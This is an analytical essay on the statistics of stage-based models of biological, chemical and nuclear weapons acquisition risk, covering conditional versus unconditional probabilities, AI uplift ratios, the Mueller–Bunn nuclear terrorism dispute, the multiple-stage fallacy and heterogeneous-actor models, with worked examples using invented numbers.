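# Critiques of treating weapons acquisition as sequential, independent and separable stages

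## How stage models turn acquisition into a product of probabilities

A stage model of weapons acquisition describes the effort to obtain a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon as an ordered list of steps, each of which must succeed. Analysts give each step a probability of success and multiply the probabilities to get the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. The United States government used a model of this kind to assess bioterrorism in 2006. In the 2020s, researchers and AI developers adopted the same approach to estimate how much access to an AI system raises the chance that someone completes every step.

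Most of the dispute concerns whether multiplying stage probabilities fits the way people actually pursue weapons. Critics point out that attackers can try again after a failure or switch to another route, that the same skills or money can help at several stages, and that help with one stage can change the work that remains at the others. How much these objections matter depends on what the analyst assumed before multiplying.

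### Why analysts estimate the parts

Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from thousands of past cases, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks with biological or nuclear weapons. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a "paucity of data" on harms directly linked to AI use. They note that the lack of recent attacks with biological weapons sets an upper bound on the risk, but this bound reveals little about how much a new AI system changes it. Analysts therefore divide the effort to acquire a weapon into stages and estimate each one, usually by questioning specialists in a structured way, a technique known as expert elicitation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this technique when no historical data exist.

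Dividing acquisition into stages has other attractions. Murray and colleagues argue that experts find narrow questions easier to answer well than a single broad one, which forces them to weigh many factors at once. Narrow stages also match the narrow tests that researchers run on AI systems, and they show where a safeguard would do most good. In the larger calculation, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is the only factor the stage model supplies, and the damage it then does. Their worked cases are cyber attacks, though they intend the method for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well.

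The approach came from engineering. The National Academies' review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, describes the 2006 government model, whose designers drew on earlier studies of nuclear reactor safety. The model has 17 stages, from the attackers' decision to begin to the detection of the attack, and experts supplied its probabilities.

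The schemes used for AI are much shorter. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divides the process into five stages, from ideation and acquisition to release. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote one research task for each stage, basing every task on a different process and agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. The scheme therefore yields five separate scores, and an analyst who wants a figure for the whole sequence has to calculate it from them.

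Walsh (2024) did that arithmetic in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*. An earlier version of the paper used a six-step "biorisk chain" that runs from forming a harmful intention, through planning, information, physical work and testing, to release. The chain came from Sandberg and Nelson (2020), who asked in *Who Should We Fear More* whether the many actors with few resources or the few with great resources pose the larger risk. In the June 2024 version, Walsh replaced the six steps with five that roughly match OpenAI's tasks.

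### From a list of stages to a product

The product follows from the definition of conditional probability. Write S1 for success at Stage 1, S2 for success at Stage 2, and so on. The chance of S2 given S1 is the share of cases with S1 in which S2 also occurs:

P(S2 | S1) = P(S1 and S2) / P(S1)

Multiplying both sides by P(S1) gives the chance of passing both stages:

P(S1 and S2) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1)

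Treating "S1 and S2" as a single event and repeating the step adds a third stage, then a fourth. For n stages the result is the chain rule:

P(all stages) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2) × … × P(Sn | all earlier stages)

The chain rule is exact however strongly the stages depend on one another, because each factor is the probability of success at one stage given success at all earlier stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines its stage probabilities this way, so it can call its product "the exact chain rule of probability rather than an approximation".

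A different product looks almost the same on the page:

P(S1) × P(S2) × P(S3) × … × P(Sn)

When each factor is unconditional, P(S2) is the chance that an actor drawn from the whole group would complete Stage 2 if given the finished result of Stage 1. The product of these factors equals the product of conditional probabilities if the stages are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another. Otherwise the two products can differ a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 actors can complete Stage 1 and 20 of the 100 can complete Stage 2. The unconditional product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The true figure is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if 16 of the 20 actors who complete Stage 1 can also complete Stage 2, and 0.01 if only one of them can.

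An analyst may be multiplying conditional or unconditional probabilities, depending on how each number was obtained. An expert asked what share of those who reach a stage get past it gives a conditional probability, whereas a test that sets every participant every task gives an unconditional one. OpenAI's participants attempted all five tasks in random order, and nobody had to pass an earlier stage to try a later one, so their scores are unconditional probabilities.

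Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, give a plain example of the unconditional product. They treat each step in a set of AI-written instructions as a Bernoulli trial, a single event that succeeds or fails with a fixed probability. If there are m types of step, and n1 steps of type 1 each succeed with probability p1, the chance that the whole procedure works is:

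p1^n1 × p2^n2 × … × pm^nm

The formula has no term for what happened at earlier steps. The calculation is sound if the steps are independent, which Kim and Potluri assume.

Risk analysts also draw such models as diagrams with gates. An AND-gate requires every listed condition to be met. A pure stage model is one long AND-gate, which is why its probabilities multiply. An OR-gate requires only one of several routes to succeed. If two routes succeed independently with chances a and b, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

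### Order, independence and separability

"Stages are multiplied" can hide three different assumptions. They do different jobs, and an analyst can give up one while keeping the others.

Fixed order means that every actor goes through the same steps once, in the same sequence. This assumption lets the analyst draw up one list for all actors, ask experts about a well-defined point in the effort, and count failure at any stage as the end of the attempt. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) explicitly adopts a version of it. The paper classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "linear", in contrast to risks that arise through feedback loops and cascading effects, and pairs linear risks with traditional risk-management techniques. Walsh is more cautious and accepts that a real scenario may not include every step in the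 chain. The assumption matters when the analyst decides to use a single list, but the multiplication itself does not depend on it, since the chain rule gives the same answer whichever event comes first.

If stages are independent, an analyst can test novices on Stage A in one study and different people on Stage B in another, then multiply the results. Models without this assumption can become very large. In the 2006 government model, the probability of an outcome can depend on earlier outcomes, and the National Academies committee calculated that its tree could in theory contain as many as 350 million paths for a single agent, built from at least several thousand distinct probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* includes less complex tools for handling dependence, such as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which events influence which, and copulas, which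 are functions that join separate probability distributions into a joint one. Murray and colleagues instead keep their model manageable by avoiding steps whose different outcomes would send an attacker down different paths, but this does not show whether actors who do well at one stage also tend to do well at the next.

Separability means that each stage can be assessed, and helped or hindered, without changing the others. Estimates of AI's effect rely heavily on this assumption because it lets the analyst change one number, hold the rest fixed and recalculate the total. Walsh states it more clearly than most. Walsh gives the scenario with AI the same steps as the scenario without it, arguing that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step or remove the need for a later one. In one comparison, Walsh also assumes that an actor who succeeds at a step does so in the same way with or without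 a chatbot, so the difference at later steps is negligible.

The claim about replacing steps was a judgement about the tools of 2024 and may not hold for later ones. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which applies the biorisk chain to an AI-enabled biological tool, accepts that new technologies could let an actor bypass some steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises the related possibility that laboratory automation and similar trends may turn some physical barriers into informational ones.

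The 2006 government model keeps a fixed order but drops independence. An analyst can also do the reverse, for instance where an actor may prepare several components in any order. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses conditional stage probabilities, so it does not need independence, but it makes another assumption that is easier to overlook. When AI lowers a barrier at one stage, the calculation raises that stage's probability and the product rises in proportion, which is correct only if the later probabilities stay the same. The chain rule does not guarantee this. It makes the product exact for one set of conditional probabilities under one set of circumstances, and AI may change several of those probabilities at once.

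Separability can fail even where independence holds. Suppose a hypothetical actor with a fixed budget has a 0.5 chance of success at Stage A and a 0.2 chance at Stage B. AI makes Stage A cheaper but no more likely to succeed, and the actor spends the savings on Stage B, raising the chance there to 0.3. The overall chance of success rises from 0.10 to 0.15, although a test of Stage A would show no improvement in its success rate. The stages are still independent because, however the actor divides the budget, the chance of success at Stage B is the same whether Stage A succeeds or fails.

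### The uplift ratio and its ceiling

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in performance on a task, due to AI, compared with the tools otherwise available. Analysts estimate the stages without AI first and then estimate them again with it. The uplift ratio compares the results:

uplift ratio = P(success with AI) / P(success without AI)

If three hypothetical stages have conditional probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04. Doubling any one of these probabilities, with the others unchanged, doubles the overall chance to 0.08, whether that stage is the hardest or the easiest. More generally, if AI raises the probability of one stage from p to q, the uplift ratio for the whole sequence is q/p, because the unchanged probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel.

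The easy stages run out of room sooner, however. No probability can exceed 1, so q/p can never exceed 1/p.

| Stage | Chance without AI | Highest possible uplift ratio | Chance of the whole sequence if this stage becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.2 | 5 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.10 |

If a stage already succeeds nine times in ten, perfect assistance with it would multiply the total probability by 1/0.9, an increase of about 11 percent. This limit matters for chatbots because their most obvious contribution is information. OpenAI reported that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than its team had expected, even without AI. If people can already find information easily, help with finding it can raise the total only slightly. Walsh reaches a similar view using the author's own rough ratings of how likely an unskilled actor is to succeed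 at each step ("low", "medium" or "high"). On those ratings, AI's effect on the steps least likely to succeed may deserve more attention than its effect on ideation.

People sometimes confuse this point with another one about bottlenecks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* observes that even very large uplift at informational stages may not substantially raise the overall probability while the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that access to information is typically only an early part of the chain, and that the likelihood of an attack may stay low even if AI improves that access. Both claims are about the absolute level of risk. The proportional increase is the same however unlikely the physical stages are to succeed, provided their probability does not change. If the probability of success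 at an informational stage rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the combined probability for the physical stages stays at 0.001, the total rises ninefold, from 0.0001 to 0.0009, but remains below one in a thousand.

Multiplying probabilities compounds modest gains at each stage, as Walsh's figures show. Walsh used the accuracy scores from OpenAI's experiment as stand-ins for probabilities, drew a value for each of the five stages from the spread of scores, multiplied the values and repeated this 10,000 times. The average product was 0.005 for people with internet access alone and 0.017 for people who also had a chatbot. At a hypothetical 100,000 deaths per successful attack, that is 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. The uplift ratio is 3.4, which a gain of about 28 percent at each of the five stages would produce.

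The figure of 3.4 is hard to treat as a measurement. OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the groups, so the calculation compounds five gains that may partly be noise. The scores also rated written answers, and OpenAI says only a full score would in principle indicate success at a stage, so half marks do not mean a 50% chance of success. Walsh presents the scenarios as theoretical and recognises that developing a plan differs from carrying it out.

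An analyst who gets a stage probability wrong can underestimate the risk and overestimate the uplift ratio, or the reverse. In the earlier example, the stages have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. If AI makes Stage C certain, the analyst reports that the overall probability rises from 0.04 to 0.10, an uplift ratio of 2.5. But if the true probability of Stage C without AI was 0.8, the overall probability rose from 0.08 to 0.10, a ratio of 1.25. The analyst's estimate of the risk without AI is then half the true value, and the estimated uplift ratio is twice the true value. Any objection to the multiplication therefore has to be assessed separately for its effect on the level of risk and on the uplift ratio.

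## How the choice and number of stages changes the answer

An analyst has to decide which stages to list before estimating any probabilities. Two analysts can study the same threat, broadly agree on how hard a typical stage is, and still reach overall probabilities tens of thousands of times apart because one lists 20 stages and the other lists three. This happened in a dispute over nuclear terrorism in the 2000s.

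### Mueller's 20 barriers and Allison's reply

Mueller (2009), in *Atomic Obsession*, called the likelihood that terrorists will build or acquire an atomic bomb "vanishingly small". John Mueller, a scholar of international relations, set out the arithmetic in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, an article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. He took the route that most experts consider the most plausible for a terrorist group and listed 20 barriers that the group would have to overcome in sequence. He then gave the group a 50 percent chance at each barrier, a figure he considers heavily biased in its favour:

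0.5^20 ≈ 0.00000095, or slightly less than one in a million

If the chance of overcoming each barrier is one in three, which Mueller finds somewhat more realistic, the overall chance falls to about one in 3.5 billion. Both figures are for a single attempt. Mueller accepts his opponents' point that no individual barrier is impossible to overcome, but argues that the chance of overcoming a long series of them quickly becomes tiny. He also considered other routes to a bomb and judged them even less promising.

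Graham Allison of Harvard University, who thought the risk far higher, argued in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009) that Mueller's approach "misunderstands probabilistic risk assessment". A group would have to complete some of the 20 steps before it could begin an attempt, so those steps have a probability of 1 once the attempt is under way. Allison considered other steps unnecessary, including one about staffing in the target country.

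Both objections are sound in principle, but under the first, an analyst who sets the probability of the preparatory steps to 1 must also count only the groups that have completed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups consider an attempt, 10 complete the preparations, and each of those 10 then has a 0.05 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.5, whether calculated as 10 × 0.05 or as 100 × 0.1 × 0.05. Counting only the 10 prepared groups and then multiplying by 0.1 again would wrongly give 0.05.

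Allison does not recalculate Mueller's overall probability, and his objections would have to apply to most of the 20 barriers to make the risk look large. Removing one barrier that has a 50 percent chance of being overcome doubles the overall probability. Removing five raises it to about one in 33,000, and removing ten raises it to about one in 1,000.

### Bunn's model of the same threat

As evidence for a higher figure, Allison cites a model by his Harvard colleague Matthew Bunn. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) starts with the number of groups that want a nuclear weapon and are capable enough to have some chance of getting one. Each group has a yearly probability of making a serious attempt. An attempt follows one of four routes to a weapon or its materials, each with its own chance of success. The last two stages are producing a working weapon, and then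 deciding to use it and succeeding.

To get the chance that an attempt ends in an attack, Bunn multiplies the probability of choosing each route by the probability that it works, adds up the four results, and multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two later stages. With his illustrative numbers, the calculation is:

(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05) × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

Bunn's equation has 0.5 instead of 0.05, but his list of values and his result show that this is a misprint. He assumes two groups, each with a 0.3 chance of making an attempt in a given year, so he expects 0.6 attempts a year. The yearly probability of an attack is then 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or about 3.4 percent, and the probability over ten years is 29 percent.

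Bunn calls these numbers "one plausible estimate" and invites readers to substitute their own. Halving both the chance of success on every route and the chance of producing a working weapon lowers the ten-year risk from 29 percent to 8 percent. The result also depends on how often groups make attempts. Bunn calculates that the known cases alone would imply a yearly chance of 10 to 20 percent per group, but he uses 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. At 10 to 20 percent, his formula gives a ten-year risk of about 11 to 21 percent. Allison points out that 29 percent matches the average answer in a 2005 poll of security experts, but Bunn says the match is a coincidence, so it lends the model little support.

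Mueller's figures describe one attempt and Bunn's 29 percent describes a decade, so the fair comparison is with Bunn's 5.6 percent per attempt. That is still about 59,000 times Mueller's more generous figure. Yet Bunn does not give terrorists better odds at a typical stage. His three factors are 0.20 for acquisition by any route, 0.4 and 0.7. A chance of 38 percent at each of three stages would produce the same total, and 38 percent is lower than Mueller's 50. The gap comes from the number of stages:

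| Number of stages | Chance needed at each stage for a total of 5.6% | Total if each stage has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 56% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 75% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 87% | 0.0001% |

Mueller and Bunn therefore disagree about whether a group that has already overcome twelve of Mueller's barriers has about a 50 percent chance at the thirteenth or closer to 87 percent. Bunn's choice of groups favours the higher figure, because he counts only those with enough skill to have some prospect of success. Allison's objections could also close the gap between their estimates if they went far enough. With ten barriers removed and a 75 percent chance at each of the other ten, Mueller's method gives an overall chance of success of 5.6 percent.

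The historical record is little help in choosing between them. Bunn's figures gave a 71 percent chance of no nuclear terrorist attack in the ten years after his article, and none occurred. Bunn warns that the choice of model structure typically introduces far more uncertainty than the choice of values within it, but he does not try to measure that uncertainty.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, calls the general problem the multiple-stage fallacy. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* describes it as listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying the probabilities to get a small number. According to the entry, people can do this to almost any proposition, including ones that turn out to be true.

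Several habits lower the overall estimate. People may multiply unconditional probabilities where the chain rule requires conditional ones. Even people who know the rule tend to revise their beliefs too little when they imagine that the earlier stages succeeded, and would revise them more if they saw it happen. They also avoid probabilities close to 1, so each extra stage lowers the estimate whether or not it is a real obstacle. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. Someone who wants a low answer also has a reason to keep adding stages.

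Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. In a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explains that he got this figure by assuming Trump had a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage of the contest. There were six stages, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6 percent.

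By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's original figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put Trump's chance of nomination at 75 percent. According to the wiki entry, a low estimate in advance may have been reasonable, but the estimates for the later stages were wrong. If Trump won the first four stages, Silver had probably misjudged the party, and the last two would then be easier as well. The sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, was also unnecessary because Trump had already won enough delegates.

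Correcting the last two stages does not fully repair the forecast. If the first four keep their 50 percent and the last two together get 75 percent, the total is 4.7 percent. Silver later thought that 10 or 15 percent would have been appropriate, according to a passage that the forum post *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes from his review of the mistake. To reach 12.5 percent, each of the first four stages would need a chance of about 64 percent. So Silver was probably too pessimistic about the early stages too. (The market price is also an imperfect guide to what he should have assumed in August, since bettors in March knew how Trump had won as well as the fact that he had.)

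In *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*, Silver calls the forecast the biggest mistake of his career and blames his reliance on a small number of past contests, in which insurgent candidates had surged and then faded. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that Silver's team had compared Trump with one such candidate, Herman Cain. Silver's explanation has little to do with multiplication, and a single overall guess based on the same history could have been just as wrong.

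### How people judge events in parts

Yudkowsky's argument depends partly on how people estimate probabilities. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, and their findings are mixed.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so a more detailed description of the same event can seem more probable. In one of their studies, participants estimated on average that natural causes account for 58 percent of deaths. Other participants estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73 percent.

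The finding about heart disease and cancer also applies to attack plans. Every stage must succeed, so the ways of failing are alternatives, just as the two diseases are. A list of 20 barriers is therefore a list of 20 ways to fail, and support theory predicts that a longer list will make failure seem more likely. A long list of routes to success can likewise make success seem more likely, so an analyst can inflate a risk by adding routes as easily as deflate it by adding barriers. Bunn's model partly protects against this because its probabilities of choosing each route add up to 1. A new route therefore takes attempts away from the others and cannot push the overall chance of acquisition above that of the route most likely to succeed.

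People also give too little weight to what a list omits. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed participants a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When they removed some branches, participants did not raise their estimate for "all other problems" nearly enough to compensate. An expert who works from a fixed list of stages may similarly neglect both the barriers and the routes that the list leaves out. However, adding detail can also lower estimates. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that naming unusual examples of a category can make the whole category seem less likely.

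In other experiments, people overestimated the probability of a sequence of events. Bar-Hillel (1973) offered participants a choice between two bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 percent were red, returning the marble each time. Most preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 0.9^7, or 48 percent. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found a more extreme error among professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another estimated the probability of a break in relations alone. The first group gave the higher estimate.

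These results are compatible because the participants did different tasks. People who judge a whole sequence at once tend to overestimate its probability because they are swayed by how likely each step looks or how coherent the story is. Multiplying the stage probabilities corrects that error. People who estimate each stage separately and multiply with a calculator can make a different error. If their estimates consistently lean toward middling numbers, the errors compound. If an expert puts every stage at nine-tenths of its true probability, the total is 73 percent of the true value with three stages and 12 percent with 20. None of these experiments involved weapons specialists estimating stages of acquisition, so they do not establish which error is larger in that setting.

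### The case for multiplying

Yudkowsky concluded that people should avoid the method altogether. Jeff Kaufman disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had used a list of stages to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing a body in the hope of reviving it later) would work, and Yudkowsky had cited the result as a particularly bad case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on success at the earlier stages, and that he gave the main alternative route less than a 0.1 percent chance. He had also hoped the estimate would be high. He conceded that it is hard to imagine a string of earlier successes and take in what they would imply, and he sees this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

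Kaufman also points out that businesses routinely multiply the rates for each stage to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase. He thinks this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a business can measure the share of customers at each step who continue to the next, so each rate is already conditional on completing the earlier steps, while analysts of weapons acquisition have to imagine the equivalent figures.

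A better argument for the method is that it gives critics something definite to dispute. Bunn defends his model by saying that it makes assumptions explicit and shows where people disagree. Allison could object to particular steps in Mueller's list because Mueller had published it. Allison's own best judgment was that, without a change in policy, the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within a decade exceeded 50 percent, but he gave no list of steps that a critic could examine.

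The multiple stage fallacy does not cast doubt on the chain rule. A reader who replied to *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, an imagined dialogue about AI safety, calls the mistaken belief that the rule is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". The reader attributes the errors to treating optional stages as required and to using probabilities that do not properly reflect earlier successes. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further, claiming with 75 percent confidence that even conditional probabilities give systematically low answers. Because the chain rule is exact, this claim can only be about the probabilities people supply.

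### Merging and splitting stages

The chain rule also provides a way to check those numbers. An analyst can merge two neighbouring stages into one by multiplying their conditional probabilities, or split one stage into two whose conditional probabilities multiply to the original, without changing the overall probability. If the overall probability does change with the number of stages, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

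To apply the test, an analyst asks for the probability of a block of stages as a whole and the conditional probability of each stage within it. Suppose an expert gives a block of three stages a 0.3 chance but gives each stage 0.5. The product is 0.125, so the expert has to lower the first answer, raise some of the others, or both. Raising all three stages to about 0.67 would remove the conflict. The same check works for alternatives. Kaufman's example is a person who puts the chances of war, war with Russia and war with China at 50 percent each. Those answers are consistent only if war with one country would always mean war with both.

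Longer lists of stages make it easier to see when the stage estimates conflict with the overall probability. The dialogue in *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* takes a proposition with a true probability of 0.9 and divides it into 24 parts. A person who gives each part 0.95, which sounds confident, gets an overall probability of 0.29. Reaching 0.9 requires an average of about 0.996 per part, which many people would hesitate to write down.

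The same test applies to Mueller's estimate. His 50 percent figure implies that a group that has already overcome ten barriers has a one in 1,024 chance of overcoming the other ten. Anyone who finds that too low for a group that has come so far cannot also accept 50 percent at every barrier. Mueller might find it reasonable, in which case his estimates are consistent. The test detects only inconsistency, though, and consistent estimates can still be badly wrong.

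The same rule applies to uplift ratios. In Walsh's calculation, a gain of about 28 percent at each of five stages would produce the overall ratio of 3.4. If an analyst splits each stage in two and assumes a 28 percent gain at all ten, the ratio rises to about 11.8, although the AI system is no more helpful. The ratio stays at 3.4 only if the gain at each of the ten smaller stages is about 13 percent.

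The number of stages also affects how much uplift appears possible. Making one of Mueller's barriers certain to be overcome would double the overall chance of success if the chance of overcoming that barrier was 50 percent, but would raise it by only about 15 percent if that chance was 87 percent. Perfect assistance across the whole sequence could multiply Bunn's 5.6 percent by at most 18, but Mueller's more generous estimate by about a million.

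## Shared causes that make stages succeed or fail together

In Mueller's calculation, a terrorist group has the same 50 percent chance of overcoming each barrier, however many it has already overcome. But groups differ, and much of what makes a group good at one stage also helps at the others. Skilled people make fewer mistakes throughout. Money pays for staff, equipment and time at every stage. A well-run organisation that keeps its work secret is less likely to break up or attract attention at any stage. Groups that succeed at one stage are therefore usually more likely than average to succeed at the next.

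The earlier stages also filter out most of the less capable actors, so the group that reaches Stage 4 is more capable than the group that started. An analyst who applies the starting group's success rate to Stage 4 will therefore underestimate the chance of success there.

### Why averages cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose that each actor has a chance a of passing Stage 1 and a chance b of passing Stage 2, and that only these chances differ between actors. Across all actors:

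mean of (a × b) = (mean of a) × (mean of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance between two stages is positive when actors who are above average at one tend to be above average at the other. Multiplying the two averages leaves out this covariance, and the omission compounds with more stages.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can become. An acquisition effort has five stages. One percent of actors are strong and pass each stage with probability 0.8, while the other 99 percent pass each stage with probability 0.05. Every actor makes one attempt, and within each group the stages are independent. The average chance at every stage is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0575. An analyst who multiplies the averages gets:

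0.0575^5 ≈ 0.00000063, or about 6 in 10 million

The correct method calculates each group's chance of end-to-end success and then averages:

0.01 × 0.8^5 + 0.99 × 0.05^5 ≈ 0.0033, or about 3.3 in 1,000

The true figure is more than 5,000 times the naive one, and strong actors account for almost all of it. The chain rule gives the same answer if the analyst uses the correct conditional probabilities:

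| Stage | Share of strong actors among those who reach it | Chance of passing it, given success at all earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.75% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 72.1% | 59.1% |
| 4 | 97.6% | 78.2% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 79.9% |

No actor improves along the way. The success rate rises only because the weaker actors drop out.

Suppose that AI doubles the weaker group's chance at each stage to 0.10 and does nothing for the strong group. The average chance at each stage rises to 0.107, and the product of the averages rises about 22-fold, to about 14 in a million. The true chance of completing every stage rises only from 0.003277 to 0.003287, a ratio of about 1.003. Multiplying averages therefore greatly understates the risk and overstates the effect of AI.

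The weaker group's own uplift ratio is 2^5 = 32, and a study of that group alone would correctly report this figure. But the group's chance of success has risen from about 3 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, which hardly matters next to the strong group's chance of about one in three.

An analyst who starts with correct conditional probabilities can still make the related mistake of updating only one of them to account for AI. With AI, more weak actors get through the early stages, so the success rate among those who reach Stage 3 falls from 59 to 37 percent, even though no actor has become worse at that stage. An analyst who raises the Stage 1 figure to its new value and leaves the other four unchanged would report an uplift ratio of 1.86.

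### When strong actors rarely attempt an attack

The ratio of 1.003 depends on strong actors making attempts as often as weak ones. They may try less often, because a state or a large organisation has other ways to pursue its aims and more to lose from retaliation. Montague (2023) writes in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that states broadly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war.

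The calculation should therefore weight each group by its share of attempts. The next table keeps the same two groups and the same AI system, and changes only how often a strong actor makes an attempt compared with a weak one:

| Attempts per strong actor, relative to a weak actor | True uplift ratio | Share of successes from the weaker group, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.003 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.3 | 23% |
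| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 | 75% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 | 97% |
| None | 32 | 100% |

The same improvement in weak actors' abilities can thus barely change the total or raise it 32-fold, depending on strong actors' motives. Tests of AI systems cannot show which will happen, because they measure what people can do, not how often they would try.

AI might also change the number of attempts. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, a post in a series that criticises leading estimates of existential risk as exaggerated, quotes an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord. He argues that as the technology spreads, the pool of people able to use it could grow thousands or millions of times larger. A larger pool is more likely to include someone with the very rare wish to cause a worldwide catastrophe. If AI made weak actors ten times as likely to attempt an attack and also doubled their chance at each stage, the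 uplift ratio would still be only 1.03 in the top row, but about 29 in the row where strong actors try a thousandth as often.

### Sandberg and Nelson's model

Sandberg and Nelson replaced the two groups with a continuous scale of actor "power", which reflects skill and resources. They assumed that power follows a power-law distribution. Under such a distribution, each doubling of power divides the number of actors by the same factor, so weak actors are very common and strong ones rare. An actor's chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve:

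p(x) = 0.5 + 0.5 × tanh(g × (x − x0))

Here x is the actor's power and x0 is the difficulty of the step. An actor whose power equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of passing it. Because tanh runs from −1 to 1, the probability runs from 0 for actors far below the difficulty to 1 for those far above it. The parameter g sets how sharply it rises in between. If all N steps are equally hard, the chance of passing them all is p(x)^N. Multiplying that by the number of actors at each level of power shows which actors are most likely to be behind a successful attack.

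In the model, the expected perpetrator is usually a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of stages falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. In the two-group example, a strong actor is 16 times as likely as a weak one to pass a single stage, and so 16^N times as likely to pass N stages. Strong actors therefore account for most successes whenever 16^N exceeds the number of weak actors per strong actor. With 99 weak actors per strong actor, the weak group accounts for 86 percent of successes if there is one stage and 28 percent if there are two. If weak actors outnumbered strong ones by a million to one, the two groups would have roughly the same number of successes at five stages.

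A technology that removes a step can therefore change who is most likely to succeed, even if it doesn't help with the remaining steps. Merging two steps only in the analysis doesn't change who is most likely to succeed.

Sandberg and Nelson make success probabilities depend on an actor's power, which avoids the mistake of multiplying averages across all actors. But they assume that the steps are independent once power is fixed, so two actors with equal power differ only in their luck at each step. In practice, one of them might have an informer in the group or a mistaken belief that affects several steps, and the model leaves out such shared causes.

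### One step that is much harder than the rest

Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most. Montague goes further, arguing that one late testing step is tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the steps before it. He suggests that few people thought about what came after the earlier steps because those steps used to be so difficult. In his view, only deliberate and well-resourced actors can produce a new biological agent with very severe consequences. Since lone individuals lack the resources and states mostly lack the motive, he regards small, ideologically driven organisations that can pool many members' resources as the most relevant threat.

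Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, whom he credits with the view that weak actors collectively pose most of the danger. But their abstract emphasizes strong actors, with weak ones becoming the greater danger only as steps disappear. The two papers are closer than he suggests, and his new contribution is the claim about how much harder one step is.

If he is right, AI assistance with the other steps matters much less than multiplying the stage probabilities implies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four stages are easy and the fifth is hard. One percent of actors have a 0.95 chance of passing each easy stage and a 0.2 chance of passing the hard one. The others have a 0.05 chance at each easy stage and a one in a million chance at the hard one. AI then makes all four easy stages certain for everyone. Multiplying the average probabilities for each stage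 gives an uplift ratio of more than 80,000. The true ratio is about 1.23, because the actors with a realistic chance at the hard stage were already likely to pass the others.

Because everyone now reaches the hard stage, the success rate among those who reach it falls from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. A stage-by-stage calculation that holds the probability of passing the hard stage fixed would miss this drop.

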